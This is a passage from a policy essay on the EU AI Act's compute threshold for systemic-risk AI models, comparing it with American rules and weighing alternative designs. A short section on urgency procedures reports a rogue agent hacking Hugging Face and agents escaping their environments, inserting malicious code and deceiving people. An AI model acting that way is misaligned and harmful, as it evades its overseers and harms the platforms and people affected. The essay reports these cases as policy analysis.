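The Commission then appears to have turned to other work. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating a model "with systemic risk". *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a summary of the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Both reports can be right, because the criteria for designation are in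 an annex and the threshold is in Article 51. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to exceed it.

Parliament and the Council also left Article 51 unchanged when they amended the AI Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. On 23 November 2026, fourteen months after the planned briefing, the Commission's online copy of the Act still gave the threshold as 10^25, and the Commission appears not to have published a draft of a new one.

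| Change in technology | Publicly visible | Answer adopted | Answer applied | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | AI Act, June 2024 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Reasoning models that need less training | September 2024 | None | Not yet | More than 2 years |
| Models above ten times the threshold | February 2025 (Grok-3) | None | Not yet | More than 21 months |

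### Raise it, keep it or measure something else?

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's July 2025 report. Even a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would probably have exempted two models from the French company Mistral. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at about 2.1 × 10^25, both far below the largest models of mid-2025.

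Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has led international reviews of AI safety, has no such commercial interest, and Bertuzzi names him among the experts who support a revision. These experts also want developers to be able to rebut the presumption. The Act already allows this in exceptional cases, so they presumably want an easier procedure. That would make a low threshold more tolerable, because the developer of a large but unremarkable model could leave the stricter tier.

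Choosing how far to raise the threshold is difficult. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical compute estimate, and only two of those exceed 10^26 FLOP. A tenfold increase would therefore have removed nearly all of the 25 from the presumption in mid-2025, including some of the most capable. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest models were often not the best ones. Raising the threshold in line with the table's trend for the largest training runs would therefore miss models that the Act is meant to cover.

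Some arguments also favor leaving the threshold unchanged. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead and want to know which rules will apply when they finish. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the issue as a test of how well adaptability fits with legal predictability. Concern about dangerous capabilities is a separate reason. If a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 can help someone make a weapon, it doesn't become safer because larger models exist. American officials faced the same question about export limits on computers.

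The wording of the AI Act favours updating the threshold. It compares a model with "the most advanced" ones and requires the threshold to reflect the state of the art, so a model that was exceptional in 2023 but is ordinary today no longer fits the definition. Older kinds of model may still be dangerous, which is a good reason to keep watching them, but the legislators would have had to write a different definition to base the stricter tier on danger.

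Some critics would replace compute or supplement it with other criteria. Meyers and colleagues question whether training compute is sufficient or even necessary for estimating risk, and they ask the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, to reconsider the role of compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), one of the six studies for the Commission, proposes a trigger based on how many people use a model directly. A biased model with 100 million users could do widespread harm even if its capabilities were ordinary.

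Developers can estimate compute before training begins, unlike user numbers or test scores, so the duties can apply before the model reaches anyone. Compute is also easy to calculate. These are good reasons to use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to treat it as a measure of danger. Article 51 avoids this in principle by letting developers rebut the presumption and letting regulators designate models below the threshold. In practice, the presumption decides most cases unless the AI Office has enough people to examine models one by one.

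### Enforcement with 36 staff

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing to provide information is punishable on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

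The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That was about one person for each model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. If the forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person will have between three and eight. The comparison exaggerates the workload somewhat, because some of the models will never be on sale in the EU and one company's models often share safety procedures. But time spent on outdated models leaves less for new ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

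A threshold set too low can therefore harm the public as well as developers, because a small regulator with too many models to watch may protect people less well than one with a shorter list. Critics usually complain about the burden on developers, but the largest ones can easily afford the paperwork.

### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure the EU chose six weeks later. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, it used 10^23, on the reasoning that a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. The figures were provisional, and the order instructed the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

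The department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data, came out four weeks later. So the general threshold ended before any known model had crossed it, although companies also had to report training runs they were still planning.

The Biden administration tried a more original design in its last week in office. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, controlled exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

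If a company released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it was the most powerful open model available, less powerful closed models would immediately drop out of the controls without an amendment to the rule. The logic resembles that of the old floor for computer exports, since a government gains little by restricting something that foreigners can already get. But a single company, even a Chinese one, could loosen American controls by releasing a model, however dangerous the newly exempt models were. Officials would also have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, a difficulty that compute thresholds are supposed to avoid.

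On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, so nobody found out how the design would work.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The revenue test reduces over-inclusion without changing the compute threshold. As training gets cheaper, universities and start-ups may cross 10^26 operations, but few of them will earn $500 million a year.

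The revenue test does not address capable models that need less compute. Newsom raised that problem in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones could be equally dangerous. SB 53 also leaves such models out, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to assess new developments each year and recommend whether to change the definitions. Only the legislature can change them.

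New York's RAISE Act started with a different definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, in an attempt to include small models that had gained abilities from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test. Under that agreement, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

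| Rule | Compute threshold | How the threshold can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Delegated act by the Commission, "when necessary" | Applied since August 2025, number unchanged |
| 2023 executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Commerce Department, regularly | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26, or higher if a more powerful open model exists | Partly automatic | Withdrawn May 2025, before most duties began |
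| California SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | New law, after a yearly recommendation | Applied since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue | New law | Due to apply from January 2027 |

On paper, the Commission has the strongest power to update its threshold, because it can act without Parliament or the Council passing a new law. California's department can only give advice, but it must do so every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If it meets that date, it will have published a view on whether 10^26 is still the right figure within 15 months of the law's signature. By 28 months after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission had not published a decision on its threshold.

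## Design choices proposed for rules on fast-growing AI capabilities

The AI Act's compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 even though the Commission can change it without a new law. A power to amend a rule keeps the rule current only if several other conditions hold. The table breaks the argument for delegated powers into five premises and gives a case for and a case against each.

| Premise | Supporting case | Damaging case |
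|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the change early | ESMA warned about brokers' networks before MiFID II applied | The first review of the high-risk AI list used incidents at least a year old |
| The power covers the outdated part of the law | The Commission could end the flavour exemption for heated tobacco | It had no power over nicotine pouches |
| The regulator has enough staff and evidence | Wassenaar's negotiators do most of the work on the EU's dual-use list | The Commission has about one full-time official for the RoHS Directive |
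| The procedure is faster than the technology | The Commission stopped the brokers' plan before the law applied | A delegated act under the AI Act takes at least eight months, enough for the largest training runs to almost triple on trend |
| Nobody blocks the change | Parliament objected to about 1% of delegated acts over three terms | Parliament vetoed the exemption for cadmium in televisions |

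An update succeeds only if all five premises hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, an update would succeed only about a third of the time. The premises aren't independent, since a regulator with more staff would probably also notice changes earlier, but the calculation shows that a power to update rules can easily fail even if it looks sound.

The argument also rests on an unstated premise, that a regulator able to act will decide to, and this premise looks like the weakest. The Commission waited almost five years after the warning about Cayla, the insecure doll, before using its power over connected devices, and it has had expert advice on the compute threshold since 2025. Many proposals for AI rules are therefore designed to depend less on a regulator's decision to act.

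### Thresholds indexed to the frontier

An indexed threshold moves with the largest models, so no official has to change it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* calls this a "frontier-connected" threshold. In its example, a regulator checks the size of the largest existing model every three months. The rules then cover any model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth that size.

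The number of models under such a rule should stay fairly steady. The paper's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. Under a fixed threshold of 10^26, the median forecast for the total rises from 47 to 81 during 2028.

The AI Act lets the Commission update its threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest, as one of several options, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. They tentatively prefer continuing assessment by a specialised regulator.

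### An indexed threshold over three years

Suppose the AI Act contained these two sentences:

> A general-purpose AI model is subject to the stricter duties if its training compute is at least one tenth of the reference value on the day its training ends. The reference value is the training compute of the largest model known to the AI Office on the first day of that quarter.

Suppose also that the largest known model in January 2027 took 10^27 FLOP to train, and that this record grows fivefold each year. One company always trains its models with 40% of the record compute. A smaller company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP every year.

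| Date | Largest known model | Threshold | Model at 40% of the record | Model of 4 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| January 2028 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| January 2029 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | Covered | Not covered |
| January 2030 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^28 | Covered | Not covered |

The smaller company's new models leave the stricter tier within a year, without anyone amending the law. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would have covered both companies throughout.

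Suppose a developer starts training a model of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in November 2027, when the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^26, and finishes in the middle of April 2028. If the record has kept growing on trend, the threshold is by then about 7.5 × 10^26 and the stricter duties don't apply to the model. If no competitor has produced a larger model since October, the threshold hasn't moved and the duties apply. The developer can't know in advance whether they will apply, because that depends on its competitors' secret plans. It can't rely on the trend either, since the largest publicly known training runs have fallen behind it.

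If a model's status were fixed on the day training begins, the developer would know its duties before spending most of the money on training. It would still not know them when planning the data centre, which Erben and colleagues place 3 to 12 months earlier. They suggest that regulators publish a non-binding projected range for future thresholds.

Legislators could also write the growth rate into the law, so that everyone would know every future threshold from the start. But if the AI Act's negotiators had decided in December 2023 that the 10^25 threshold would rise fivefold a year, it would have reached about 8 × 10^26 by September 2026. That is more compute than the largest publicly known training run used, so the presumption might have caught no new model at all.

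Indexing has a deeper problem if a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on how it compares with other models. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. A model just under the January 2030 threshold would then be as capable as one trained with 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP using January 2027 methods. That is about 340 times the compute used to train the largest model in January 2027, yet the developer would avoid the stricter duties because even larger models existed by 2030.

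Erben and colleagues would leave the spread of older capabilities to other rules, and they point out that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Their answer is reasonable, but it again depends on the AI Office having staff to find those models.

A leading developer could also raise the threshold for everyone by announcing one enormous training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators have no independent technical way to check the compute that companies report. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that companies are very unlikely to hide large runs, since they would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government. Exaggerating a run would cost much less, though. Erben and colleagues also suggest basing the index on the trend across several developers, which would reduce the effect of any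 single figure.

### Triggers based on measured capabilities

Automatically adjusting a threshold does not help if the threshold uses a poor measure. Caputo (2025) warns of growing evidence that the trend toward ever-larger pre-training is ending, which would have serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. A law could instead rely on tests of what a model can do.

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions to be "dynamic and capability-focused". For example, a law could impose strict security duties on a developer once its model lets people with no training in biology complete a set laboratory task twice as often as people who have only a search engine. The duties would apply whether the model gained this ability from more compute, better algorithms or distillation.

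In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that duties triggered by a model's dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to look for them. The public depends largely on developers for information about what their models can do, so a law that imposes duties when developers find such abilities could leave everyone knowing less. They add that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about how to detect some of them, such as a tendency to deceive.

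Compulsory testing would remove much of developers' incentive to avoid learning what their models can do. The law could use compute or spending to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide which take on heavier duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports a similar division, with compute as an initial filter but never the sole basis for high-stakes decisions. Developers might still test half-heartedly, so the regulator would have to repeat some tests or pay others to repeat them.

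Capability triggers need updating too. In the biology example, the comparison group's search engine may start answering questions with AI. The group would then do better, so the same model would appear less dangerous.

### Rules for developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large companies, regardless of which models they train. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company knows its own budget, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies.

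This approach avoids many disputes about training compute, such as whether a month of work counts twice if a developer has to repeat it after a failed training run, and whether the compute used to generate artificial training data counts. Another is whether a small model is covered if it is built on a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Legislators could settle each question, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the answers to be intricate, hard to keep current as practice changes, and possibly different in each American state.

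Rules for companies can deal with risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Developers could also report new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose failures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

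A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Existing law already allows related companies to be treated as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be obvious.

Small companies are a harder problem. A $1 billion trigger would miss a firm that spends $50 million a year, even if it built a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks that need their own rules, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. This supports entity-based rules as one part of a system, and they don't claim more than that.

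The $1 billion figure would need updating as AI spending grows. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right, and legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold, according to the text quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The additional duties depend on revenue, which is a weaker test than spending because a start-up with $2 billion from investors and $20 million in sales could train one of the world's largest models without taking on those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's text would cover that start-up once it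 planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

Another entity-based design would have the industry update the rules. A 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The developers' engineers would probably notice an outdated rule before legislators did, but their employers would also have a reason to weaken it. To address this, the article proposes carefully designing the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency. The federal government was considering such a body.

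### Expiry dates and review calendars

The RoHS Directive offers a model for expiry dates. A similar rule in the AI Act might make the 10^25 threshold lapse on 2 August 2028 unless the Commission confirms or replaces it. If the stricter duties lapsed too, developers would gain from every delay, as companies with RoHS exemptions do. If the threshold instead moved to a default formula, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model, the stricter duties would still apply while the Commission decided.

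Expiry dates can also create pressure for emergency postponements, as they did with medical devices. Postponements are less likely if the result of letting the date pass is tolerable. An expiry date would arguably do more good on the exemption for high-risk AI systems already on the market, since most of that exemption has no end date.

A milder option is to schedule regular reviews. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the compute threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how efficient algorithms have become. A stricter rule could require the Commission, by 1 March each year, either to adopt a new figure or to publish its reasons for keeping the old one. If the Commission did neither, someone could take it to court, as Sweden did over hormone-disrupting chemicals.

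California's Legislature receives yearly recommendations on SB 53 but is free to ignore them. The criteria for these recommendations, listed on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, are a useful test for any threshold. They favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that let companies know earlier and more simply whether the law covers them. An indexed threshold does badly at letting companies know early, while a spending trigger does well on everything except perhaps verification, because private companies needn't publish their research budgets.

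When reviews follow a known schedule, companies can time their releases and disclosures around them, and a breakthrough may come just after a review. Erben and colleagues therefore propose letting the regulator call an extra review when something important happens.

The length of the legal procedure is also a problem. If the Commission reviewed the threshold every year and each change took eight months, a new figure would stay in use until 20 months after the review that produced it. With fivefold yearly growth, the largest model would by then be almost 15 times as large. Reviews twice a year would cut the gap to 14 months and the growth to about 6.5 times, but each review would begin before the previous change had taken effect. On either schedule, officials would have to base the threshold on a forecast.

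### Urgency procedures

Erben and colleagues also mention emergency adjustments for unexpected breakthroughs. The AI Act has no urgency procedure for delegated acts, but legislators could add one for cases where a new technique suddenly makes a whole group of models dangerous to public security.

Some emergencies of another kind have already occurred. In July 2026 Stan reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Uuk reports that by October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was citing cases from that summer in which agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

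A new compute threshold would not have stopped any of these agents. When one model causes trouble, authorities need power over that model, and the AI Office now has that power. An urgency procedure would be useful mainly if the danger came from many small models at once, for instance after someone published a cheap way to give them a dangerous skill.

Officials might use the emergency procedure to avoid scrutiny, so changes made under it could lapse after six months unless the Commission adopted them again through the ordinary procedure.

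### Reporting first, heavier duties later

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider some form of disclosure the minimum for frontier developers. Disclosure suits a transition period because companies can report accidents before anyone has agreed on how to prevent them. A law could require large developers to report serious incidents from the day it enters into force, and give them two more years to meet its requirements on design and risk management.

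Several frameworks already include incident reporting. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models set different deadlines according to severity.

Early incident reports would have improved the Commission's first review of the high-risk list, which relied mostly on news stories. If developers of the listed systems had reported serious incidents from August 2024, the Commission would have had 21 months of first-hand evidence when it published the review.

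Meyers and colleagues point out a related gap in the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models in the systemic-risk tier must report serious incidents, but developers of other models have no comparable duty. If the threshold for that tier is too high, the AI Office will not receive the reports that could reveal the mistake. A reporting duty should cover more models than the heavier duties do.

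The AI Office's evaluation unit is small and may not have time to read every report. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how authorities learn from experience under the AI Act, warns that local lessons reach European standard-setting slowly "even under the best conditions". Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Meyers and colleagues propose safeguards for confidential information and common reporting formats, which would make the reports easier to compare. A report that nobody reads at first would still be available for the next review.

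### Start dates tied to standards

Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's plan to start the AI Act's high-risk rules once standards were ready. Waiting for standards spares companies some guesswork, but it also gives standards committees influence over when the law starts, and many committee members work for companies that will have to comply. The public might also wait a long time for the rules to start. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The duties of those models' developers did not depend on standards, so they could begin in August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply.

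A final date, as in the Commission's plan, limits this risk if legislators don't postpone it. Legislators could also let each duty start when its own standard is ready, so that one late standard doesn't delay the other duties. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. With six months' notice, the duty to have a quality management system could have applied from April 2027, eight months before the current date. Not every duty can be separated, however. A quality management system, for example, has to include procedures for managing risk, which have their own standard.

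### The case for stable rules

Frequent updates also have drawbacks, and some people would rather have a stable rule that is slightly out of date. Training a large model typically takes two to six months, after up to a year of planning. If the rules may change during that time, a developer can't estimate its costs or promise customers a release date. Large companies can employ lawyers to follow each change, but small ones often can't.

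The United States is an extreme example of flexibility. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation by the advocacy group ARI, says that in 2026 the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Officials who work this way can respond to a new capability within days, but developers can't predict what they will allow, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors equally.

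Democratic control is another reason for caution. Choosing who must obey a law is a political decision, even when the rule is a numerical threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations to address opponents' concerns. The change kept the decision with the legislature but made the definition slower to update.

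American courts may require Congress to spell out what an agency can change when it updates a legal definition. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two developments that limit federal agencies. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency with only a vague power to keep definitions current could therefore lose in court.

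Quick updates can also be wrong. Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Suppose a regulator had raised its threshold to 10^26 in the summer of 2024, when training compute still seemed the best guide to a model's abilities. That September OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that o1-mini fell below that threshold.

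Meyers and colleagues would keep the law stable by putting general principles in it, such as a duty to cooperate in identifying and reducing risks, and leaving the details to guidance. Fixed categories become outdated quickly, and AI agents that move between tasks already fit poorly into the AI Act's two main categories, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The GDPR supports their view that broad wording lasts, but companies waited years for courts and regulators to explain what that wording required.

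Legislators could also wait and pass a new law once they understand a problem better. The ban on sexual deepfakes passed quickly this way, but most EU laws take much longer.

These arguments are much stronger for duties than for numerical thresholds. The wording of Article 51 has not changed since 2024, but its effect has, because training a model with 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year. A developer that has no extra duties today may acquire them by keeping up with its competitors, so a fixed number gives it less certainty than it appears to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert working group, concludes that thresholds must be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models can't stay the same for a decade, as a duty to report serious incidents could. Developers should get notice of a new threshold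 before they commit to a training run.
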